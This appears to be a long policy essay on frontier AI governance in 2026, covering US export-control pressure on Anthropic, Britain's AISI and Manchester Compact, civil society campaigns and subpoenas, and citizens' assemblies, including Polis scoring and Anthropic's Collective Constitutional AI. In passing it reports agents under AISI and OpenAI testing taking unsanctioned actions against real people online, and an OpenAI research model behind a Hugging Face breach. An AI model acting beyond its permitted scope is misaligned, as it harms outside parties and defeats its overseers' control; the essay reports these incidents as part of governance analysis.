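The United States has shown that a government can stop a model. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order created no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the outcome a de facto licensing system.

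Export controls restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, and Congress did not design them as a way to approve AI models. Yet ten days after OpenAI's blueprint proposed to leave CAISI without power to block a release, the department that houses CAISI used them to keep two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days. The American government can therefore put pressure on AI companies even without a formal right to test their models. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic may well treat a voluntary framework as compulsory.

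This helps the case for government testing in one respect, because only a state could have acted so quickly against a company's commercial interests. It also makes the rules more important, and the administration has not released them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to release the framework. Democrats have also demanded its release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to share information about it.

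The groups in that coalition disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that they should be able to see the rules. Without the text of the rules, a smaller developer can't tell whether its next model will qualify, members of Congress can't check whether officials treat companies alike, and voters can't hold the government to account because they don't know what it has promised to do.

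### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain publishes far more about its testing than the United States does about its framework, but has less power over the largest developers, most of which are American. In November 2026 its government tried to turn the institute's expertise into international influence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, had reported in September that Burnham wanted to use Britain's turn in charge of the G20 group of large economies to broker an agreement on AI. On 30 November Burnham gave a committee of senior MPs an outline, and the government named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. It has four principles:

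- People can control AI systems, and can tell when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good ends such as medicine and science, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had asked the institute to publish a letter it had sent the day before. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by the MP who questioned the prime minister, includes the letter's main conclusion that the institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current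 safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

In this case, government testing worked roughly as its supporters hope. Specialists inside government formed their own view and told the prime minister in plain language, and the public could read the letter the next day. Burnham also told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

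The practical measures are more modest than the principles. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and will offer help to other countries and to developers that want an independent evaluation. The government will spend £500 million, on top of an earlier £200 million, on testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It has not said in its announcement how much of this will pay for testing.

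Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government is putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. The government does intend to pass a bill that would make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. These services are likely victims of AI-assisted hacking, and the bill would put no new duties on the companies that train the models.

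A sensible reason for this order is that a British law on its own might lead an American developer to delay its products in Britain or stop sharing models early, while a rule that the G20 countries adopted together would be harder to avoid. But the G20 works by consensus among governments that include the United States and China, and its declarations are not binding. Britain could give AISI a legal right of access while it negotiates. That right would at least cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

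### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that government testing currently depends on the companies' goodwill. Testers who need to be invited back may be gentler. Developers also choose which models to offer for testing, and tests before release would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Byrne pointed out to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would really accept the new principles. Burnham replied that people in the companies were themselves worried and had said that intervention was needed, but he did not report a commitment from any of them.

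Defenders of voluntary access can point to its results. AISI got access to a model with its safeguards off and published unwelcome findings about it. Developers also gain skilled testing that many of them could not do as well alone, especially where it draws on classified knowledge. These are good reasons to expect cooperation in ordinary times, but they offer little reassurance about a company that suspects its new model will fail. The obvious remedy in that case is a legal right of access that extends to models in internal use.

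Secrecy is easier to deal with. Some of it is necessary, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals. AISI's report still gave the number of runs, the costs, the setup error and the reasons for doubt. Rules about which models qualify for testing and what follows from a bad result are less sensitive than those details. If American officials fear that publishing their criteria would show rival states what worries them most, they would be justified in removing certain passages but not in withholding the whole framework. State disclosure laws apply to developers, so they don't require officials to publish it.

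A government can also abuse the power to test. It could hold back a model because its developer had criticised the president, or rush through a model from a friendly company, and outsiders would struggle to notice without published criteria. Trump's threats against AI companies make this risk realistic. Even without bad faith, ministers can change what testers look for. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and removed bias from its remit. The Trump administration dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name a few months later.

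Other fields protect technical staff from political interference. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch sits inside the Department for Transport, but regulations guarantee the independence of its investigations and let its inspectors demand evidence. Parliament could give AISI similar protection and a duty to publish. The United States would need an act of Congress to do this securely, because a president can undo an executive order at will.

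Staffing may be the hardest problem in the long run. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service but far below what frontier developers pay. Some of the people planning SAFA worried about CAISI's resources. The Zero Energy test shows why a shortage of specialists matters. The successful attempts probably cost several thousand dollars in model usage altogether, at medians of $168 and $429 a run, but the range took specialists five months to build. Skilled staff can also have accidents. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. OpenAI had the same kind of accident that month, so both need stricter containment, and AISI's accident is only a weak reason to leave testing to the industry.

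More money would let the institutes hire more people, but the models may still improve faster than anyone can build tests for them. AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. It can get more use out of Zero Energy by making the conditions harder, and it plans a version that separates breaking into the network from moving around inside it. Ministers would learn more from a range with a live security team, since most large organisations have one, but it would also need more of the specialists whom the developers are trying to hire.

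## The case for civil society as a check on companies and governments

A government that tests frontier models also decides what to publish and whether to act on the results. Supporters of a stronger role for civil society argue that governments, like companies, have reasons to play down the risks of AI. They want organisations independent of both to gather evidence, speak for the people AI affects and press for rules.

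### Why a government might side with the companies

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, describe two pressures on governments. Companies can outbid public bodies for skilled staff, so officials come to depend on consultants, or on the companies themselves, when they make AI policy. Politicians also want economic growth but have little public money to spend on it, so they find it hard to refuse a company that promises efficiency on condition that regulation stays light. Because no country wants to scare off investment, all of them may end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

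Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro suggest breaking this deadlock by involving another actor. That would work only if the new actor changed what governments stand to gain or lose, for example by making inaction lose them votes.

The same state that writes the rules for AI also runs its own AI systems, with privileged access to sensitive data, as Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global Index on Responsible AI*. A ministry that relies on a company's model has some reason to keep quiet about the model's failures. Governments can also share a company's legal interests. Hurowitz (2026), in *Trump Admin Tells Court*, reported that the US Justice Department had filed a brief supporting OpenAI in a copyright suit by The Intercept and other media companies. The suit is not about safety, but the same administration oversees OpenAI's safety testing.

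Some governments publicise the risks, as Britain's did with AISI's letter. But the case for civil society as a counterweight requires only that governments will sometimes play down a risk and that voters can't easily tell when.

### What the groups do

Outsiders can conduct some investigations without anyone's permission, as the Nightingale researchers did when they exposed the German wiki incident by searching the open internet. Such searches can't find agents that stay inside a company's own systems. Outsiders can investigate those systems only if they have a legal power to do so or the company's consent, as embedded evaluators do.

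Other groups draft and promote bills. Encode, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, worked on California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *OpenAI #15*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as saying the group had three full-time staff. Encode shares the credit with Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, and with other groups that promoted it. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

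SB 53 also gives some whistleblowers legal protection. It forbids developers to punish employees who manage critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible managers. It does not protect these employees if they go to a newspaper or a campaign group, as the OpenAI workers who spoke to The New York Times did.

Lawsuits can make companies change their products as well as pay damages. In 2024 the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit, helped Megan Garcia sue Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. The company's chatbots play fictional characters. A year later it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with them, though by then regulators and legislators were also pressing it.

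Lawsuits can also force out information that a developer would not volunteer. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright won access to 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). A suit by Elon Musk revealed the private journal of OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The judge in the copyright case then ordered OpenAI to hand over the journal there too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

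In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier without telling the police. In CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), Caio Machado of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says that the company gave the chat logs to the federal police after a legal request but at first refused to share them with the province. British Columbia obtained them only by suing. Its case is one of 38 that OpenAI faces in a US federal court.

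Discovery is a slow way to inform the public, and a company can make it slower. In the copyright case, the judge found that a witness for OpenAI was not properly prepared, and that his answers and a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. Courts often order the parties to keep what they receive confidential, so the public may see a document only if somebody uses it at trial. The plaintiffs who got furthest were newspapers, a billionaire and a provincial government, all of whom could afford a long lawsuit.

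The effects of public campaigning are the hardest to prove. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a year later the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The campaign may have helped, but the summer's incidents were reason enough for the leaders to act, and testing is a milder measure than a ban. Other campaigners try to influence elections. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned American politicians in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation.

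### Established harms or frontier risks

Civil society has long disagreed about which risks to put first. In November 2023, seven organisations and five individuals who attended the Bletchley summit issued a joint statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. The summit was about frontier models, but the signatories wanted governments to start with harms that AI was already causing. Software was influencing workers' pay and deciding who received benefits, and they pointed to a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and other problems.

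They argued that states should first build the institutions to enforce the law against current harms, because a state that cannot do this would be unprepared for future ones. They also objected to treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts, because this would concentrate power in the companies. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues take that objection further, arguing that the question of who controls frontier AI and who benefits from it matters more than the pre-release tests that took up much of the summit.

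People who put frontier risks first reply that some of them could be irreversible, so governments can't deal with problems in the order they arrive. The main question is how far the same institutions could handle both frontier risks and present harms. Independent testing and legal liability would probably work for both, but a regulator that audits welfare software for bias may have nobody who can tell whether a model can break into a network.

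By September 2026 many groups had moved frontier risks to the top. ARI (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined 19 other organisations and five individuals in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. They cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They had three main demands:

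- The government, and not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, and audits should be compulsory.
- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to add stricter rules.

The second demand covers models used internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The third contradicts what OpenAI asked for in its blueprint. The letter lists safety rules for children's use of chatbots only among other measures that deserve attention, and it leaves out discrimination and surveillance.

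The signatories were a broad group. Safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Individual signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator.

Thirteen days later, as company leaders signed the White House Accord, another coalition called for a worldwide halt. The title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives its size. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) carries the statement. The signatories want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI at once, companies to stop work and investors to stop paying for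 it. The halt would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify models against internationally agreed standards, and the models have working shutdown mechanisms.
- Companies disclose their spending on safety, their serious incidents and their failed tests.
- Companies prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and executives face criminal liability if they don't.
- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some forms of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.
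- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The halt could last for years because the first condition depends on standards that countries have not yet agreed on. Its scope is also unclear because the signatories define frontier AI broadly, as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. A government would need a more precise test to tell a company which models to stop building.

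| | Communiqué, November 2023 | Senate letter, 16 September 2026 | Moratorium call, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Established harms such as discrimination | Catastrophic and possibly existential risk | Both |
| New frontier models | No call to stop | Allowed under binding standards | Halted until five conditions are met |
| Source of the rules | Regulators enforcing old and new laws | Federal government, with states free to go further | Governments, through a binding international agreement |

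The two camps have come closest to agreeing on remedies, where their differences were always small. The 2023 signatories already wanted enforceable law and independent testing, and wrote that companies must not "mark their own homework".

Digital rights groups and AI safety groups have also taken up each other's concerns. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns against AI surveillance, still distrusts the company heads who warn of disaster, but in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, called unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights, "if not humanity itself". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) listed the manipulation of children and systematic violations of human rights alongside the loss of human control. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Pause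 AI, which campaigns for a halt, all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

But they have not merged. None of the 12 signatories of the 2023 communiqué signed the Senate letter. Some are British and had no reason to sign, but the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and CDT are American. The groups also disagree about how much to restrict AI development. Greer wants rules that don't undermine open-source models, and a halt to all frontier development would probably undermine them.

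### Whom the groups represent

Nobody elected civil society organisations, though some readily claim to speak for the public. They usually reply that they can't compel anybody, since they only publish and lobby, as companies do, and elected legislators decide. That is a good answer when a group is writing to senators. It is weaker when the group takes on a formal task such as certifying models, because it then exercises power and ought to be accountable to somebody for it.

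Some civil society groups are more accountable than others. Members of a teachers' union can vote out its leaders, while a research non-profit with one large donor answers mainly to its board and that donor. A government that wants to know what the public thinks can also ask citizens directly, through surveys or organised deliberation.

Poorer countries have little voice in most of these groups. The 2023 signatories admitted that the summit's organisers had invited only a small part of civil society, and asked for more people from outside the richer countries of the Global North. The 2026 Senate letter is an American document for an American legislature, although the companies it concerns sell worldwide. The moratorium call did somewhat better, with the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda among its supporters, but one signature does not show who wrote the text or chose its priorities.

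This gap can hide safety problems. Machado mentions research that found GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had less reliable safeguards in languages that AI developers had neglected. Newer models may do better, but tests in English can't show that. A Nigerian group that used a model in Hausa or Yoruba might notice failures that testers in London or San Francisco would miss. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, add that data centres are draining water in drought-affected regions and that such harms often affect the most vulnerable people most.

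Governments could help by giving local groups a formal role in making policy. In their index, Adeleke and colleagues score countries on this and on the work civil society groups do themselves.

### Money, expertise and the charge of partisanship

A few donors pay for much of the work on AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The next wave of money depends on two AI companies going public. If the listings succeed, people who grew rich from AI companies could pay for much of the scrutiny of those companies.

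This means a funder could quietly steer the field by choosing which questions to pay for. It doesn't prove that the researchers will go easy on the companies, and Redwood and METR's report on the Hugging Face breach did not favour OpenAI. Publishing every large grant would let outsiders look for signs of this steering. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro want sustainable funding that protects the groups' independence, but don't say where it would come from.

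Most groups also lack the staff to test a frontier model. Encode's three employees could not have run anything like the Zero Energy test, but they didn't need to, because a lawyer can read a safety framework, compare it with what a company did and draft a legal duty to disclose. For claims about what models can do, though, groups without technical staff rely on the few that have it, such as METR, Redwood and FAR.AI, or on former employees of developers. An error by one of those sources could spread through a whole coalition.

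The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, made a broader attack in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It described a self-reinforcing system in which companies commission evaluations, safety organisations interpret alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and public fear then gives the evaluators more power. It compared the people involved to those who had policed social media, and called them "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts".

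The point about incentives is reasonable, since organisations that propose compulsory evaluation may gain work and influence from it. The evidence of partisanship is much weaker, and is largely made up of personal connections, such as to an adviser to an OpenAI programme who had suggested limits on Donald Trump's Facebook account in 2021, and the political opinions of METR's chief executive. Neither shows that any test result was wrong. OpenAI itself confirmed the Hugging Face breach, and conservative groups signed both the Senate letter and the request that the White House release its secret testing framework.

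The foundation also fears that people who define "safe" AI will control what it is allowed to output. The demands in the Senate letter give little reason for this fear, because they concern standards, evaluations and state powers and never mention political content. However, the moratorium's supporters count misinformation among AI's harms, and any rule against it would need careful limits to protect free speech.

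### Legal pressure on critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* cites NBC News for the number. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit over the company's turn away from its non-profit origins.

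Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. While California was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin's home. OpenAI wanted evidence of any links with Musk or Meta, but it also wanted the names of all Encode's funders and every document and communication about SB 53. Calvin objected that OpenAI had no right to his private messages and did not hand them over.

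Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine way to find out whether competitors were funding or coordinating the critics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that having a sheriff deliver them was standard and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He also said the request for "all" documents was normal opening language that lawyers then narrow.

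Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk but fits the demand about SB 53 poorly, because Encode's messages to legislators about the state bill had little to do with Musk's claims. The public has an interest in who pays for advocacy, but OpenAI's demands went well beyond funding.

The Midas Project had even less to do with Musk's lawsuit. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had taken no part in the case and had never received money from Musk. OpenAI still subpoenaed the group for its funding sources and all documents about OpenAI's governance and restructuring. Johnston said this meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to on the subject. Insurance brokers later refused to cover the group, and he blamed news coverage of the dispute. A subpoena can therefore hurt a small organisation even if no court enforces it. Former employees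 may also be slower to talk to a group if a company might obtain its messages.

In July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate foreign influence on debates about AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Two months later, House Republicans urged the federal tax authority to examine non-profits that oppose data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

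Foreign governments do try to influence such debates, and the law already requires their lobbyists to register. The July letter names one network, funded by a businessman based in China, but it also asks whether "any organizations" that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. An inquiry that broad could reach groups with no foreign money, and even those it cleared would have to pay for lawyers.

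## The case for putting safety choices to ordinary citizens

Companies, governments and campaign groups all say they act for the public, and any of them could ask the public what it wants. Supporters of a direct role for citizens argue that AI safety depends partly on how much risk to accept, and for whose benefit. Those are questions of values, on which experts have no special authority.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

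Suppose experts agreed on every fact about a new model, including that it would speed up the search for new medicines and that releasing it would carry a 1% chance of a cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week. They still couldn't deduce whether to release it, because that depends on how to weigh the patients who would gain against the patients who would suffer, and technical expertise doesn't help with that judgement. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that people often treat AI as a highly technical issue when it raises dilemmas about values, which those affected should discuss.

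Many of the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. A patient in one of those hospitals may never have used an AI product, and so can't avoid the danger by switching to another company. The democratic legitimacy argument is that people should have a say in decisions that could seriously harm them. Austin argues that most people, if asked, would refuse Altman's trade of some harm for the technology's benefits. Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, finds that people who worry about AI also leave the public out. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, but their statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

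This argument limits what experts can claim, but it isn't yet a reason to prefer an assembly of citizens to a parliament, which voters elect to make this kind of choice. Supporters of assemblies can answer that an election bundles hundreds of issues together, and that legislators have donors and a party to think about. A citizen chosen by lot has neither, and can spend several days on one question. But voters can't remove that citizen afterwards, which is a good reason for assemblies to advise legislatures rather than replace them.

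Some decisions suit citizens much better than others. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* recommends assemblies for setting values and acceptable risk in advance, and for judging later whether institutions acted legitimately. It would leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, and emergencies to officials acting within limits that an assembly had helped to set. In the Hugging Face case, tracing OpenAI's agents through the company's logs required specialists. But a panel of citizens could have said in advance when a company must stop a test, and could judge now whether OpenAI's staff were right to let one continue after the alarm of 27 June.

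### Three forms of public input

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, deliberate and give a judgement. Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet over several weekends and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a larger sample of people answer the same questions before and after the discussion, to see whether they change their minds.

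Online deliberation can include thousands of people, who mostly respond to one another's ideas through software. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues tested a process in which GPT-4 turned points of agreement into draft policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft before a final vote.

Developers also seek public input themselves. A company may use a mini-public or an online platform, but it chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers.

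### How Polis measures agreement

Polis is an open-source web application for large online deliberation. Taiwan used it to work out rules for Uber and Airbnb (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, then divides them into two to five opinion groups.

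Polis then looks for statements that all the groups support. Small and colleagues call the measure group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) uses the name group-informed consensus. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

Multiplying these estimates across the groups gives the score. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate, so a single "agree" gives 2/3 rather than 1.

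In a hypothetical example, one group is about four times the size of another. The larger group strongly supports statement X and the smaller group rejects it, while both mildly support statement Y.

| | Large group, 798 votes | Small group, 198 votes | Agreement among all voters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 759 agree: 760/800 = 0.95 | 19 agree: 20/200 = 0.10 | 78% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
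| Statement Y | 479 agree: 480/800 = 0.60 | 119 agree: 120/200 = 0.60 | 60% | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

X would easily win an ordinary vote, but Y scores nearly four times as high. The small group has close to a veto with a fifth of the votes.

That protection covers only groups the software detects. A minority scattered across the map, such as people with a particular disability, gets no estimate of its own. The scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so a pass mark from one consultation can't simply carry over to another. Because the method selects for agreement, it also tends to discard the questions that divide people most, which may include the most important choices about risk.

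### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a developer writes down principles, known as a constitution, and trains a model to prefer answers that fit them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public supply the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment, which ran as follows:

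1. **Recruitment.** A survey company found 1,002 American adults who mirrored the adult population in age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily in race, which the company's tools did not cover. The researchers screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because trials without this filter had produced poor data.
2. **Submission of statements.** The researchers began with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any, and they submitted 1,127.
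3. **Moderation.** The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also cut "The AI should report illegal activity", because their chatbot had no means of doing so. An agent with access to email does have the means, so a consultation held now would have to keep that question.
4. **Voting.** Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, which found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.
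5. **Drafting.** Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This put the effective pass mark at 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% agreement in each group. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
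6. **Training.** Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often told the model what to do than what to avoid. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test for social stereotypes. It scored about the same as the other model on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%).

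Human raters saw no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly favoured Anthropic's own model on harmlessness. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so raters would be expected to prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

These results are good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. They are weaker evidence that the public controlled the model, because the researchers couldn't directly measure whether it followed its constitution. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Decisions about risk are largely about such conflicts, but participants voted on each statement separately, without discussing trade-offs.

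*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Polis's scoring partly addresses this, since one large group can't pass a statement alone. But a statement that 85% of each group supports will pass however strongly the other 15% object.

Anthropic did not make the method its normal practice. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and the model itself but not from the public. The company evidently could reach people, since in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But those interviews were about how people used AI and what they hoped for from it.

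### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. In August 2025 it compared those rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and gave reasons, without reading the rules.

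OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranking model's training and not from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The figure is also limited because OpenAI chose the prompts and all participants had to be able to read English.

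Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers that participants had not been asked to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation if the rules were loosened. Such dangers are a sensible reason to overrule a first reaction to a single prompt, but they are also a reason to inform participants and ask again. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them.

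OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's investments in public feedback. In 2023 an earlier OpenAI programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public, but Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks nothing that followed matched the company's reach.

### Assemblies and deliberative polls in 2025 and 2026

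In spring 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County, in Washington state, met for three weekends to advise the county on its use of AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that organisers sent thousands of letters and chose a demographically representative group from those who replied. Each member received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. Members questioned specialists in law, government and technology, and acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim trying to get help from an unhelpful automated operator.

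One dispute was purely about how much risk to accept. A group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. An engineer can measure the error rate, and it would help to know how often human staff make mistakes, but neither fact determines how many errors residents should tolerate.

Recommendations needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when AI helped answer a resident's email, and a permanent oversight board that included residents. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, rather than to replace whole departments, got 79%, which is one vote short if all 29 members voted.

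Some members changed their minds. A software engineer who used AI every day said he had begun to think about social effects and fairness. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", came to see the value of AI translation. These are members' own accounts, so they can't show how opinion changed across the whole assembly.

Deliberative polls can measure that better, especially with a control group that answers the questions but does not join the discussions. Without one, a change in opinion might come from the week's news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273, plus 52 participants from Colorado and a control group of 67. The participants discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, health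 care and housing. Colorado had repealed and replaced that law by June 2026 (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*).

A month after that poll, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

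The sponsors' responses were vague. Cohere's Joelle Pineau said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls consultation "an important step" and expresses hope that the forum can be a blueprint for others, but does not commit Meta to changing its products.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of development

None of these exercises covered whether companies should build more powerful models, or how fast. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly on both questions. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of developers and national governments.

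Some people compare the race between AI developers to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that another will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. If the AI race is a stag hunt, companies and countries need assurance more than coercion. Independent evaluators can provide some assurance by checking whether developers keep their commitments. But developers engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results.

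The comparison holds only if developers prefer a joint slowdown to winning. A company that expected a permanent advantage from arriving first would keep racing even if it trusted the others to slow down, and an assembly without powers could not stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a better remedy for that case, which is a supervisor with authority to halt development.

A global assembly would take years to organise, so in her August essay Landemore suggests starting with a consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The consultation could produce a draft within months. Online deliberation would then improve the draft, and national assemblies followed by a global one could amend or replace it. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would have influence but would not be enforceable in court.

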